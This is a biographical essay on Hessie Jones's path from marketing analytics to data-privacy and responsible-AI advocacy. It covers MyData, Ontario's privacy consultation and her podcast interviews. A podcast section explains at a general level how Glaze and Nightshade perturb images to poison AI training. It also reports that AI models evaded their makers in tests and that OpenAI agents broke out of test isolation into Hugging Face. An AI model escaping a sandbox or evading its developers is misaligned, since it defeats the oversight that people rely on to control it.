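# Hessie Jones: from digital marketing strategist to privacy and responsible AI advocate

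## Marketing and customer data: the career up to 2015

Hessie Jones is a Canadian technology strategist and writer who focuses on data privacy and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She contributes to Forbes and has worked with startups at Altitude Accelerator, a Canadian organisation that trains founders and prepares them to meet investors. Her first career was in marketing, and she spent much of it studying customer behaviour so that companies could sell more to their customers.

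Most of the available information about those years comes from profiles that Jones or an employer supplied. The profiles have fairly similar lists of employers, but they give few dates and few descriptions of what she did in each job.

### Banking, advertising and Yahoo!

Jones earned an honours degree in business administration from Wilfrid Laurier University, in Ontario, in 1990. On an ExpertFile speaker profile from about 2015, she lists management positions at the web company Yahoo!, the bank Citi, the agency ONE Advertising and the media-buying group Aegis Media. Their order is uncertain. Altitude Accelerator's short biography mentions banking, then advertising, then startups, but this may not be chronological.

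Her later profile at Cognitive World, a think tank and publication on AI, lists direct marketing, database marketing and loyalty programmes among her disciplines. Direct marketing means sending offers to named people, and database marketing means choosing those people from records the company already holds. The profile doesn't link either skill to a particular employer, but a bank is an obvious place to practise both because it sees its customers' income and spending every month. Two large Canadian banks, CIBC and Scotiabank, appear with Citi on the profile's list of brands she worked "with/for", which doesn't separate employers from clients.

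Jones credits the launch of Yahoo! Answers with drawing her into social media. Search Engine Journal's *Yahoo Answers Launches* described a service where users could ask a question on any topic and other people would answer it. None of the profiles specifies her role in the launch, but the product would interest a marketer because users' questions show what they are worried about or thinking of buying. Jones recalled that Yahoo! was experimenting in 2004 with what she called "behavioural performance", presumably the use of people's online activity to make advertising profitable.

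The profiles also list Overlay.TV, a startup in Ottawa, but again don't give Jones's job there. According to The Wire Report's *Ottawa company launches video-commerce platform* (2008), the company's software let publishers lay pictures, words and graphics over an online video and link them to products on other websites. A viewer could, in principle, click on a jacket in a clip and land in a shop. When the platform launched in February 2008, more than 600 marketing affiliates, including Amazon.com, iTunes and Wal-Mart, had agreed to accept the resulting traffic.

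### How behavioural profiling works

Jones also worked in "behavioral and ID profiling", according to Cognitive World's profile. Behavioural profiling means inferring a person's interests or likely actions from records of what they do, usually to target advertising or offers. The technique is older than the web, and its basic steps are much the same for mailed letters and banner ads.

It starts with records. A shop has its receipts and loyalty cards. A website has page visits, searches and clicks, and it needs some way of telling that Tuesday's visitor is the same person as Monday's. The usual tool is a cookie, a small text file that a site stores in the visitor's browser and reads again later. Mneimneh (2023), in *Surveillance Advertising*, adds advertising identifiers and browser fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its particular combination of settings. (Mneimneh also notes that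 "behavioural advertising" is the supporters' name for the business. The critics' name is in the title.)

Next the company finds what customers who took up an earlier offer had in common beforehand, and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those buyers. Someone who has looked at three mortgage pages in a week, for example, gets a high score for a mortgage offer. The company then sends the offer to customers who score above a cut-off. Each campaign is also an experiment on the customers, because the company records who responded and uses the results in the next round of scoring.

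Gray's *Data-Driven Direct Marketing* describes how the industry used to "spray and pray", blanketing an area with ads, and now prefers to reach the most likely buyers. The new approach needs more and more data, and simple arithmetic shows why. In an invented example, a retailer has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 would buy if an offer reached them. Sending each offer costs $1, and each sale earns $40 before that cost.

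| Invented example: who gets the offer | Offers sent | Buyers reached | Earned from sales | Result after sending costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 loss |
| Best prospects, judged by past purchases | 20,000 | 600 | $24,000 | $4,000 profit |
| Best prospects, judged by past purchases and web browsing | 10,000 | 500 | $20,000 | $10,000 profit |

An offer is worth sending when the chance of a sale, multiplied by $40, exceeds $1, so the retailer needs a response rate above 2.5 per cent. Mailing everyone gets 1 per cent. Using purchase records raises the rate to 3 per cent, and using browsing records raises it to 5 per cent. The retailer in the last row reaches fewer buyers than the one in the first but still does far better, because it no longer pays to mail so many people who won't buy.

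The browsing records are worth $6,000 to this retailer on a single campaign, so it would rationally pay up to that amount for them. With perfect knowledge, it would send 1,000 offers to 1,000 buyers and clear $39,000. Its guesses are never perfect, so it always has a reason to add another kind of record. On this calculation, it has no reason to treat any fact about a customer as off limits.

Jones has recalled developing a business in 2011 on similar reasoning. It aggregated transaction records, and she thought about how much more effectively it could sell with more information about individuals.

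### ArCompany

By early 2015 Jones was running ArCompany, a firm she had founded to do social intelligence, the analysis of public conversations on social media to guide business decisions. Such firms typically collect public posts that mention a brand, sort them by subject and tone, and look for recurring complaints and people whose opinions others repeat. According to her speaker biography at Startupfest, a startup conference, the firm grew out of her years as a marketer, when search engines and social media began to change advertising and she wanted to work out how they would change companies from the inside.

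Companies can use social intelligence without profiling anyone. A coffee chain, for example, can learn that people dislike its new cups without knowing who they are. But a company can also add posts to a customer's file, and Jones's talks from the period lean toward this use. In December 2014 she spoke in Toronto on "social CRM". Customer relationship management (CRM) is the practice of keeping a running record of a company's dealings with each customer, and the social version adds what the customer does on social media. She had earlier spoken in San Francisco about selling through Facebook (2012) and making money from online forums (2013).

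ArCompany also asked people directly for their views. Jones curated weekly think tanks there, and according to her Startupfest biography, she learned from them about the generational divide in a changing technology landscape. Her guest episode of the podcast Heart of Marketing was billed as offering several takeaways from a "millennial think tank". On ExpertFile she describes a regular broadcast in which people of all ages talked about what they valued, and she complains that brands, marketers and news organisations stereotype Millennials, Generation X and baby boomers.

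In May 2015, Jones gave a talk titled "Generation Next: Targeting the Millennial Market" at a Toronto conference. A generation is a crude profile because it predicts what someone wants from their birth year. Marketers can improve on it by talking to people or by collecting more detailed data about each of them. Jones was doing both, and she doesn't seem to have felt any conflict at the time.

She also wrote for the Huffington Post as an outside contributor, and for Digital Journal, WhatsYourTech and the marketing site SteamFeed. According to Heart of Marketing's notes, she wrote for Switch & Shift, Talent Culture and the software company SAP as well. She described her theme as adapting to change, in marketing practice and in how consumers think and behave.

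### *Evolve: Marketing (^as we know it) is Doomed!*

The same theme runs through the book she wrote with Daniel Newman, a marketing executive and business author. Newman's firm, Broadsuite, published it on 21 January 2015, and a bookseller's listing, Bookswagon's *Evolve* (2015), gives its length as 390 pages. Yohn (2015), in *Brand Book Bite from Evolve*, describes it as a collection of essays by people from the business world, with commentary, interviews and case studies by Jones and Newman, and recommends flipping through it until a heading catches the eye.

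Jones and Newman set out their thesis in *Evolve*, a September 2015 magazine article that shares the book's title. They argue that marketing has always been about controlling the message, and that companies have lost that control. Customers now search, read reviews, ask friends and compare prices on a phone while in the shop. The article cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that buyers direct 60 to 80 per cent of the buying journey themselves. Online ads get a weaker response than before, and customer loyalty is harder to keep.

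The book recommends that companies put more effort into keeping customers, which the authors consider far cheaper than finding new ones, and let customers help design products. It also recommends that the chief marketing officer work closely with the chief information officer, who runs the company's data systems, and be responsible for the customer's whole experience, including after the sale. The authors were fairly cautious about how quickly this would happen. They expected television to go on building awareness for brands that could afford it, and they thought the separate departments of large companies, which often hold duplicate records of the same customer, would be the hardest thing to change.

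Much of the book is about word of mouth. According to an excerpt printed with the article, 98 per cent of business owners call it their main source of new business, but only 3 per cent have a strategy for it. The book's case study is Columbia House, the mail-order music club that sold "13 CDs for a penny" and then kept sending monthly selections until the member cancelled. In Yohn's retelling, the company faced angry complaints on social media and first audited what people were posting about it. A marketing manager then went into the forums, dealt with old grievances one by one, and asked users what a new offer should contain. Orders came in as soon as the company posted the offer.

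It's a good story about listening to customers, and it shows social intelligence in use. It is weaker as evidence because Yohn reports no sales figures and no comparison with what a better offer would have achieved without the forum work. Columbia House is also on Cognitive World's list of brands that Jones worked with or for, so she may have been describing her own project.

Praise for the book also calls for caution, because some of it came from people with ties to the book or to Jones. Jure Klepic, writing in HuffPost in February 2015, called it "the Ogilvy manual for the 21st century", after the advertising executive David Ogilvy. Yohn found the title "overly sensational" but the analysis balanced, and had written one of the book's essays. Bell (2015) warmly recommended the book in *Join Hessie Jones for a Special Author Q&A Today* and explained that Jones was a former boss and a very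 good friend.

### Data and privacy in 2015

Data is central to the remedy in *Evolve*. A company whose customers are hard to reach and quick to leave has to know them better, and Jones and Newman wrote that data would let it predict what buyers were going to do. They expected information from social media to give "a stronger profile view" than purchase records, and to help the company decide whom to target and how to word its messages. This information would add customers' conversations to the kind of browsing data in the invented retailer's accounts.

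Jones was more cautious about what such data could do than many people selling it. In remarks that Klepic quotes, she pointed out that big data is unstructured, which makes it hard to develop standards for it. She thought it was valuable because it recorded events that had already happened, whereas businesses often guessed who their ideal customer was and what made that person buy.

The book included a chapter on privacy, "The Dichotomy of Privacy and Increasing Data Transparency", and another on how big data makes things easier for marketers. Klepic's account of the two chapters raises the question of how much knowledge is too much, and ends with the advice that marketers should collect only what they need to keep their promises to customers. This advice would limit a company that took it seriously, but only loosely, because a company that promises well-timed, personal offers can argue that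 it needs nearly everything.

Newman gave Rampton (2015) practical reasons for the interest in privacy. Consumers were becoming more aware of how companies used their data, regulators needed to catch up, and marketers who thought data was someone else's responsibility would end up in "murky waters". On this view, privacy is mostly a risk to the brand. Newman's list of eight disciplines for the modern marketing department includes being "data evangelists", but none is about privacy.

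Scientific American's *When Big Data Marketing Becomes Stalking* discussed Turnstyle, a company that had placed hundreds of sensors in businesses across downtown Toronto to pick up signals from passing smartphones. In December 2014, Jones took part in a session in the same city on data security, mobile advertising and geofencing, which triggers a message when a phone enters a chosen area.

Phone tracking of this kind is hard to reconcile with the picture of the customer in charge. *Evolve* describes shoppers' power over which product to buy, which a phone does increase. But the media scholar Joseph Turow, interviewed in Annenberg School for Communication's *Privacy in the Era of Big Data*, reported that Americans mostly don't think what they get for their data is worth it and feel powerless to refuse. Marketers often assume the opposite, that people hand over their data because they like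 what they get in return. If Turow is right, customers can choose what they buy and still have almost no control over the data collected about them.

Jones would later make that second kind of control her main cause, but in 2015 she was still approaching it from a marketer's point of view. Her ExpertFile profile lists a sample talk titled "The Future of Data and Performance", whose summary begins by calling big data and privacy "two sides of the same coin". It then describes the growing amount of personal information that people produce as they act and talk online, with mobile phones adding more. The summary doesn't mention privacy again and ends with the question of how marketers should use all this information to benefit their business.

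## From customer analytics to data rights

After ArCompany, Jones worked with at least two AI companies. By the time she joined Altitude Accelerator as innovations manager, she was also arguing that people should have more control over data about them. None of her profiles gives a date for this change or connects it to a particular event.

Two undated biographies help a little in dating Jones's turn to privacy. The one at Startupfest lists 17 years on the internet and doesn't mention privacy or ethics. Altitude Accelerator's announcement of her appointment lists 20 years and says she had begun "delving into the potential harms" of current technology, especially where demand for data is growing. If both counts are right, the biographies are about three years apart. But conference biographies leave a lot out, and *Evolve* already had a chapter on privacy in 2015, so her interest may well have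 grown gradually.

### Cerebri and Salsa AI

Altitude Accelerator lists Cerebri among the startups where Jones worked, but doesn't state her role or the company's product. She also cofounded Salsa AI and was its chief marketing officer. Her Startupfest biography describes Salsa AI as an organisation building "Artificial Intelligence for everyone", a phrase that doesn't identify a specific product.

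In a single sentence, Altitude Accelerator credits her experience in advertising technology, customer journey analytics, and profile and behavioural analytics with leading her to study the harms. Customer journey analytics means arranging a customer's dealings with a company in order, from the first ad through web visits, purchases and complaints, to learn what usually comes before a sale or a cancellation. To do this, the company has to recognise the same person on a phone, on a laptop and at the till. Records that revealed little separately then begin to show that person's daily life.

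The explanation is plausible because someone who works with these systems sees how much they reveal. In 2011 Jones had thought about how much more effectively a business could sell if it knew more about each person, an idea that is less comfortable from the customer's side.

### BEACON

Jones also worked at BEACON, the Better Ethics and Consumer Outcomes Network, according to Altitude Accelerator, which again doesn't give her role. BEACON's founder, Joe Toscano, had worked inside Google as a consultant from the agency R/GA. In a 2020 DataEthics4All talk, *Our Role as Responsible Technologists with Joe Toscano*, he said he left because he objected to how the industry used data and tested products in developing countries. He sold almost everything he owned and lived out of his car for two and a half months while giving talks.

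BEACON has a for-profit arm, BEACON Labs, which helps companies turn ethical problems into product changes that benefit consumers and raise revenue. Its non-profit arm, the BEACON Institute, educates the public. The organisation also tries to help policymakers understand technology well enough to regulate it.

Toscano argued for working with companies mostly because it would be faster. He thought regulation might take five or ten years and consumer demand could take generations, whereas a company that expects to earn 15 per cent more revenue from an ethical fix will act quickly. He hoped to change business practice this way in two or three years. He also thought regulation was necessary and was taking part in work on it.

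This works only when the ethical option is also the more profitable one. In the invented retailer example, browsing records add $6,000 to the profit from each campaign. To persuade the retailer to give up those records, BEACON Labs would have to show that customers' greater trust was worth more than $6,000. Sometimes it will be, but when it isn't, the retailer has no commercial reason to stop using the records.

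### The MyData principles

The MyData movement starts from people's rights. Bowyer, Lähteenoja and Wilson (2025), in *MyData in Motion*, trace it to Finland, where its founders developed a white paper with the Ministry of Transport and Communications in 2014. According to MyData Global's *About the MyData Declaration*, organisers then met in Brussels, Paris, Helsinki, London and Berlin and agreed to write common principles and set up a legal body. The principles appeared in 2017, and the body, MyData Global, followed in 2018 as a non-profit based in Finland. By 2026 it had over 100 organisations and close to 400 individuals as members. Jones's profile at Cognitive World lists her as a member.

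MyData Global's *Declaration of MyData Principles* begins with the complaint that only organisations have the power to collect personal data, trade it and make decisions with it. Many countries already give people data rights, meaning claims over information about them, such as the right to see, correct, move or delete it. The declaration's authors consider these rights mostly formal because few people know about them and companies' practices often obscure them. They want "one-click rights" that are as easy to use as a good online service. They set out six principles:

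| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human-centric control | People can give, refuse or withdraw consent, and can eventually negotiate the terms |
| Individual as the point of integration | Records from different organisations come together through the person they describe |
| Individual empowerment | People have the tools and skills to use their data for their own goals |
| Portability | People can download their data or send it to another service in a format that machines can read |
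| Transparency and accountability | Organisations explain what they do with data, do only that, and take responsibility for the consequences |
| Interoperability | Services share technical standards, so that no company can lock a person's data in |

The second principle is the least familiar. Combining different kinds of personal data makes the data more useful but also increases the risk to privacy. The retailer combines purchase and browsing records on its own computers, for its own purposes. Under MyData, the combining would happen through the customer.

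A person applying for a mortgage might have an account with what the movement calls an operator, a service that manages data on her behalf. At her request, it fetches her pay records from her employer and her spending records from her bank, and lets the lender see what it needs for the application. It can also log who viewed which data, and she can later withdraw the lender's permission. Several operators would compete for her business while exchanging data with one another, much as telephone companies connect each other's calls. Bowyer and colleagues report that MyData Global has certified more than 70 operators.

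Bowyer and colleagues go further and suggest that people keep their own "vendor relationship management" systems, where they would list companies and signal what they want to buy. At present, companies list people in customer relationship management (CRM) systems. The change would reverse a large part of Jones's old trade, in which she was giving talks on social CRM in 2014.

MyData Global describes its approach as combining "industry need for data with digital human rights". It avoids the slogan that people should own their data. A shop and its customer can both use the record of a sale at the same time, and both have a fair claim to it. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer rights to see data, intervene in its use and take part in decisions that rely on it.

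Operators have a serious weakness, which Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge. An operator passes on the person's wishes but has no power of its own over a large company. If the lender refuses to deal with an applicant who won't hand over everything, she can give in or look for another lender. Withdrawing permission doesn't by itself erase a copy the lender has already made. To make the lender accept less data or delete its copy, she would need a law and someone to enforce it.

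### MyData Canada and the Ontario proposal

Jones is a cofounding member of MyData Canada, according to Cognitive World. Lucy Yang, an entrepreneur working on digital identity and privacy, joined MyData Global in mid-2020 and soon set up the Canadian hub with "a few other Canadian members", according to a University of British Columbia profile of Yang, which doesn't name the others.

A hub is a group of members who promote MyData in their own city, region or country. According to MyData Global, members who want to start one must apply to the parent organisation, speak to someone who has founded another hub, and get the board's approval. Members can direct half of their membership fee to a hub. CDÉACF's *My Data Canada*, an entry in a French-language directory, lists the Canadian group's activities as awareness-raising and training.

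The hub's first major project was a response to Ontario's consultation on privacy law. According to Blakes' *New Ontario consultation on private sector privacy*, the province had no general privacy statute for private organisations. Outside the health sector, the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covered them, but only for information they collected in the course of commercial activity.

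The consultation ran from 13 August to 16 October 2020. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* describes an online survey, two virtual town halls and an invitation to experts and organisations to send written responses. The government was already considering ideas that MyData's supporters would like. Its *Strengthening privacy protection in Ontario* proposes giving individuals more control over how private organisations collect, use and transfer their information.

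Yang's profile gives the title of the hub's submission but doesn't describe its recommendations. The MyData principles suggest that it favoured portability and easier ways to withdraw consent, but this is a guess from the group's general aims. Jones's part is also unclear, because Yang's profile credits Yang with contributing and none of Jones's profiles mentions the submission.

The government also heard other concerns. Michaluk, Parghi and colleagues wrote *Our submission in response to the Ontario consultation (private sector privacy law)* as lawyers for Ontario businesses that a new law would affect. Lisa Austin and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto argued in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Improving private sector privacy for Ontarians* that lawmakers needed to rethink what data is and how it behaves. If they were right, giving people more rights over their personal records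 would not be enough.

On 17 June 2021, Ontario published a white paper with more detailed proposals. That September, in *Leave no Ontarian Behind* (2021), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario urged the province to pass its own law whether or not Ottawa reformed the federal one.

Ontario doesn't appear to have passed its own private-sector privacy law by mid-2026. The Government of Ontario's page still describes such a law as under consideration. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, from 2026, lists Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia as examples of provinces with private-sector privacy laws. Ontario did change its privacy rules for public institutions through a bill in April 2026. Rosenberg (2026), in *Canada*, notes that the bill also retroactively removed the records of the premier and cabinet members from the public's right of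 access.

Federal reform has also been slow. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, bills introduced in 2020 and 2022 to replace PIPEDA failed, and the government introduced a third, Bill C-36, on 15 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) presented it as a way to protect children's data and build trust in the digital economy.

So the hub's first project has had little effect on provincial law. The submission may have influenced the 2021 white paper, but a white paper doesn't give people in Ontario rights they can enforce against companies.

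### PIISA and the responsible AI groups

Cognitive World also lists Jones as a cofounding member of PIISA.org, without explaining the acronym or what the organisation does. She was a member of a council at Women in AI Ethics, which promotes the work of women in the field. According to Altitude Accelerator, she was also active in Technology for Good Canada and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that brings together people who work on responsible technology.

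Like MyData, these groups deal with privacy, but they also address other issues. Their subject is closer to responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI with attention to fairness, privacy, accountability and harm. Neither biography describes anything Jones did in these groups, so her affiliations with them are better evidence of her interests than of her influence.

### Individual control and harms to society

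Jones advocates data sovereignty. She wants control over who holds and uses personal data to move from companies to individuals. According to Cognitive World's profile of her, she believes the future will bring less data surveillance and more control for each user. She also expects decentralisation, the spread of systems that don't depend on one central company, to transform every part of society and industry.

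Jones has a good argument for letting customers refuse data collection. A retailer profits from each extra record it can use for targeting and bears almost none of the harm from the customer's loss of privacy, so it will tend to collect too much. A customer who can refuse has a reason to weigh that loss against the benefit of a better offer.

But she has much less reason to consider the harm to other people. Suppose that 99,000 of the retailer's 100,000 customers agree to share their browsing and 1,000 refuse. The retailer learns from the 99,000 that people who buy certain groceries late in the month are often looking for loans. It already has the grocery purchases of the customers who refused, so it can add those who fit the pattern to a file of people who are short of money, even though everyone chose freely whether to share their browsing.

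In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a Stanford University white paper, King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that largely unrestrained data collection harms society in ways that people can't address by exercising individual rights alone. They trace the problem to the Fair Information Practices, principles from the early 1970s that still underlie most privacy laws. The drafters assumed that the state had a legitimate need to collect data about its citizens, and focused on treating the people in its records fairly. Later versions applied the same approach to companies. Individual control also works poorly for some data. A genetic test, for example, reveals something about the customer's relatives, who may never have agreed to it.

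Tessono makes a similar case about Canada in *Beyond Personal Information*. Platforms can remove names from data, combine it and infer how groups behave, then sort people into categories that anti-discrimination law doesn't protect. A law that covers only information about identifiable people can fail to cover these practices.

King and Meinhardt still see a role for individual control. They want companies to ask before collecting data, so that people who do nothing keep their privacy. They also want governments to support intermediaries that automatically exercise people's rights for them, which is close to MyData's idea of an operator. Their remaining proposal, to open the sources of AI training data to scrutiny, relies less on individual choices.

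Automation matters because controlling one's own data takes a lot of time. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person had more than 240 online accounts in 2022. Spending ten minutes a year checking the settings on each would take 40 hours. People with little time or confidence would probably check the least.

*MyData in Motion* contains something like the movement's answer to the objection. Bowyer and colleagues distinguish data that comes from a person, data about a person, and data that affects a person without necessarily being about them, such as wastewater data that helps a government decide on a lockdown. They ask whether MyData should empower groups and societies as well as individuals, and suggest that people should have a say over data that affects their lives even if none of it is "theirs".

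Bowyer and colleagues concede most of the objection here, though they offer this as questions for the movement to discuss. It would also change what control means, because if a town votes to allow the monitoring, a resident who objects has had a vote but can't withdraw. That seems right for wastewater, where one household's refusal could spoil the results for everyone, but it is very different from each person deciding who may use their data.

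Jones's profiles don't discuss this problem, although her concerns go beyond individual privacy. According to Cognitive World, she thinks people also need to learn how AI affects policy, culture and jobs. Control over personal data would help with some of this, but it wouldn't give workers much say over whether employers automate their jobs.

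## Writing and podcasting on AI and privacy

Jones's work as a writer and podcast host is better documented than her membership in advocacy groups. She has written for Forbes since about 2018, and she hosts Tech Uncensored, Altitude Accelerator's podcast. The podcast transcripts are especially useful for working out her views because they distinguish her opinions from her guests'.

### Towards Data Science, Cognitive World and Forbes

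Cognitive World describes Jones as an active contributor to Towards Data Science, Forbes and Cognitive World itself. Towards Data Science is an online publication where people who work with data explain their methods, so its readers include people who build the sort of profiling systems she came to worry about. Forbes reaches the business readers she already knew from marketing. The profile doesn't date her work for any of the three.

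The best evidence of how long Jones has been at Forbes is a remark by the AI journalist Jing Hu, who said in a 2025 episode of Altitude Accelerator's podcast, *Balancing Innovation, Human Judgment, and Connection in the Workplace*, that Jones had been there for seven years. The podcast's credits, *Creators and Guests*, still mentioned Forbes in November 2025, but they don't show how recently she had published there.

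A Forbes contributor is an outside writer who publishes on the Forbes site under their own name. Staff reporters are employees; their editors assign and check stories, and their employer usually restricts outside work on the subjects they cover. Contributors mostly choose their own subjects, often have other jobs, and typically get less editing before publication.

This arrangement suits Jones, who cofounded MyData Canada. Few newspapers would let a staff reporter who covers privacy do the same. Her advocacy gives her contacts and knowledge of the field, but readers need to know which organisations she belongs to because she may be writing about her allies.

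One example is her report on the first Responsible AI Ecosystem Summit, which Women in AI Ethics held in New York on 24 October 2024. Jones wrote the report with Ryan Panela for Altitude Accelerator. In the headline, they credit the summit with paving "a pathway towards inclusive economic prosperity", which is a large claim for a first summit. Jones has been on one of Women in AI Ethics' councils, and the group's founder, Mia Shah-Dand, has been a guest on Tech Uncensored. The report may be accurate, but Jones wrote it as a supporter of the group.

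Jones also wrote an article for the accelerator on whether companies will need stricter data security as they adopt large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. She begins by observing that these models have changed how people communicate, do research and work. She introduced Altitude Accelerator's podcast episode *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* in nearly the same words, adding that breaches were already common with older, narrower kinds of AI. She seems to reuse material between her podcasts and articles, which is normal for someone who does both.

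### Tech Uncensored

Altitude Accelerator describes Tech Uncensored as a bi-weekly podcast about news and topics that startups care about. By November 2025, Jones had hosted 48 episodes and her colleague Samie Husain had hosted seven. Many episodes offer founders practical help on subjects such as pitching and US tariffs, and one features a company that makes sustainable materials for fashion.

Several guests work on privacy. Andy Yen founded Proton, which sells encrypted email, and Jeff Shiner runs the password manager 1Password. Lucy Yang of MyData Canada has also appeared. Listeners should take into account that Yen and Shiner have a commercial reason to tell founders that privacy matters, though the two may well be right.

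Jones described her concern about AI training data in an episode with Amir Feizpour, a former quantum physicist who runs an AI company. They spoke soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Feizpour explained that developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in text from across the internet. Jones objected that companies had scraped the web indiscriminately, and she doubted that anyone had thought about "the privacy implications".

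Scraping is a harder problem for data rights than the retailer's customer file, from which the retailer can delete a single customer's row. A language model doesn't keep a separate record for each person in its training text, so it's much less clear what a company would have to delete if someone withdrew consent.

Jones and Feizpour disagreed about the remedy. She hoped a US executive order would lead to audits of AI companies, and questioned whether secretive companies would open up unless the law forced them. According to Altitude Accelerator's transcript, Feizpour thought regulation usually arrived years late and companies knew how to get around it. He preferred to help entrepreneurs build alternatives on better terms. Jones partly agreed, but thought somebody also had to bring some morality into it.

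Both remedies have problems. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Feizpour himself pointed out that very few organisations can afford to train the largest models. He hoped that open-source models would help, but a startup that builds on another company's model also builds on whatever data that company scraped.

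### Copyright and Ben Zhao's tools

Artists have a similar complaint about scraping, but they can already sue under copyright law. In early 2025 Jones discussed their position with Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, in Altitude Accelerator's *Generative AI is a Crisis for Copyright Law*. She counted at least 30 major copyright suits against generative AI companies by late 2024, including one in which the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of misusing more than 12 million photographs.

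Jones expected the artists to benefit from a recent ruling against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. The ruling probably helps them less than she suggested, because Ross's tool searched for existing material and didn't generate anything new, and the judge noted that the case did not involve generative AI.

Zhao's team has built two tools that artists can use without going to court. Both rely on a difference between how people and computers process images. An AI model converts an image into numbers that represent its features, and small, calculated changes to the pixels can change those numbers greatly while the picture looks the same to a person. In a well-known early example, researchers altered a photo of a panda so that a model identified it as a gibbon.

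The first tool, Glaze, protects an artist's style. To imitate an artist, people often train an existing image generator further on that artist's work. Glaze slightly changes 80 to 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture before the artist posts it, so a model trained on dark charcoal portraits might produce something closer to Jackson Pollock.

The second tool, Nightshade, changes what a model detects in a picture. A photo of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the model processes it as a cat. A company that scrapes enough of these photos ends up with a model that draws dogs badly. Zhao compares this to putting hot sauce on your own lunch in case somebody steals it. He wants to make scraping so expensive that companies prefer to pay for licences.

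Nightshade is meant to penalize large companies that ignore a person's wishes, which MyData's operators have no way to do. But one artist's poisoned pictures will do little to a model trained on billions of images, so each artist relies on many others to take part.

Timing also works against artists. Zhao told Jones that some alteration will always fool a given model. He may be right, but an artist has to choose one alteration and publish it, and a company can then take its time to find a way to remove it. Pictures that companies scraped before the tools existed have no protection.

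Jones suggested to Zhao that critics might accuse him of harming beneficial AI. Zhao asked what beneficial AI they meant, and argued that text and image generators had few uses that justified the damage. He was more worried about money. He said the injured parties in the music-sharing cases of the early 2000s were record companies with large legal teams, whereas now the companies accused of infringement have the lawyers.

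Jones also asked whether people were losing control of AI, and mentioned models that evade their makers in test environments. Zhao thought the models had no intentions and that people were really losing control to the technology companies. His reassurance about the models has held up poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposedly isolated for a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without needing human-like intentions to do so.

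Other episodes from 2025 dealt with power over information. Altitude Accelerator lists one on politics, central control and privacy, which Jones opened by saying she would "draw a line in the sand" about data that year. Another covered Meta's decision to stop using outside fact-checkers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta began the change in the US, where it replaced the fact-checkers with notes that users write and rate.

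### Emily Reid and women in AI

In Altitude Accelerator's *Emily Reid, CEOAI4All*, Jones interviewed the head of AI4ALL, a non-profit that trains students from groups underrepresented in AI. Jones began with statistics, including a 2018 World Economic Forum figure that women made up 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide. She then asked what happens when companies give machines human characteristics, including a gender.

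Reid's example was the voice assistant, which usually has a woman's name, a woman's voice or both. Some developers defend the choice by saying that users respond better to female voices. Reid accepted that this might be a legitimate reason, but she thought developers should also consider that the female default presents women as helpers. She expected a more mixed industry to discuss such choices more carefully. That seems likely, although a mixed team with the same test results could still choose the same voice.

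Jones had asked a coaching chatbot how to give a difficult message to a highly sensitive person without a confrontation, and she thought its advice was good. She then asked Reid about people who come to depend on such a chatbot, and about who would be liable if someone were harmed by following its advice. Reid also raised privacy, since people tell these chatbots personal things. She thought a chatbot might help lonely older people in the short term without addressing the cause of their loneliness.

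Jones also suggested that investors might impose some discipline before legislators did, because investors were nervous about generative AI and wanted people who understood the technology to examine it before they invested. This view is closer to Feizpour's faith in markets than Jones's earlier call for audits was.

### Writing with a chatbot

Jones was most candid about AI when discussing her own writing in the 2025 conversation with Hu, a former biochemist who led technology products for about a decade before turning to journalism. Jones had found Hu through an article about why thinking hurts after using AI, in which Hu admitted to sending emails and publishing material without checking them.

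Jones opened with adoption figures from the company Hostinger, which said that 78 per cent of companies use AI, or 280 million of the world's 359 million. The 280 million seems to come from applying a survey result to every company on earth, most of which are tiny and unlike the ones that answer surveys about AI.

When ChatGPT came out, Jones said, she could "bang out" about five articles in a week. She gave it an interview transcript, asked for an outline, and then told it to generate the article instead of writing from the outline herself. The draft included conclusions the chatbot had added, but she had wanted only the facts. She spent "a whole hell of a lot of time" re-editing and restructuring the text to fit her style. She didn't say where the articles appeared or whether she published all of them.

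She also didn't say how many hours she saved overall. Suppose an article normally takes five hours to write and one to edit. If the chatbot cuts the writing to one hour but the editing grows to four, she saves one hour and spends four of the remaining five correcting the chatbot's prose. The added conclusions are a particular risk in journalism, because a smooth sentence that goes slightly beyond what the interviewee said is easy to miss, and a contributor may have no editor to catch it.

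Hu once spent her time the same way, restoring things AI had cut from her drafts, such as asides to her readers. She now starts with her own idea, has AI ask her questions about it, and takes over much earlier. By the end she uses only Grammarly to check the text. She advises people to find the point in a task where they should stop using AI and carry on alone.

Jones also described a smaller habit: she had begun asking a chatbot to replace repetitive verbs such as "stated", then decided she should go back to using a thesaurus. She said the quicker method was making her lazier and that she had been losing her ability to think of simple words. A few months earlier, she had raised a similar fear with Zhao about a teacher who used ChatGPT to write report card comments and could finally get home before seven.

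This led Jones to an MIT study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which she described as evidence of "cognitive decline". Hu corrected her, saying the right term was "cognitive offload", meaning that people hand some mental work to a tool. Decline would be a lasting loss, and the study ran for only about four months.

In Hu's account of the study, researchers split 50 to 60 people into three groups to write essays with AI, a search engine, or neither, and recorded their brain activity as they wrote. The search group still had to understand the topic well enough to know where to look, while the AI group needed to remember little more than a prompt. People who went straight to AI tended to remember less of what they had written and to feel less ownership of it.

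Hu thought Jones's fear of a lasting decline might still prove right. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for 10 to 30 years, along with a control group that didn't use AI, which would be hard to find. Jones's trouble with simple words is consistent with a lasting decline, but she may just have been out of practice.

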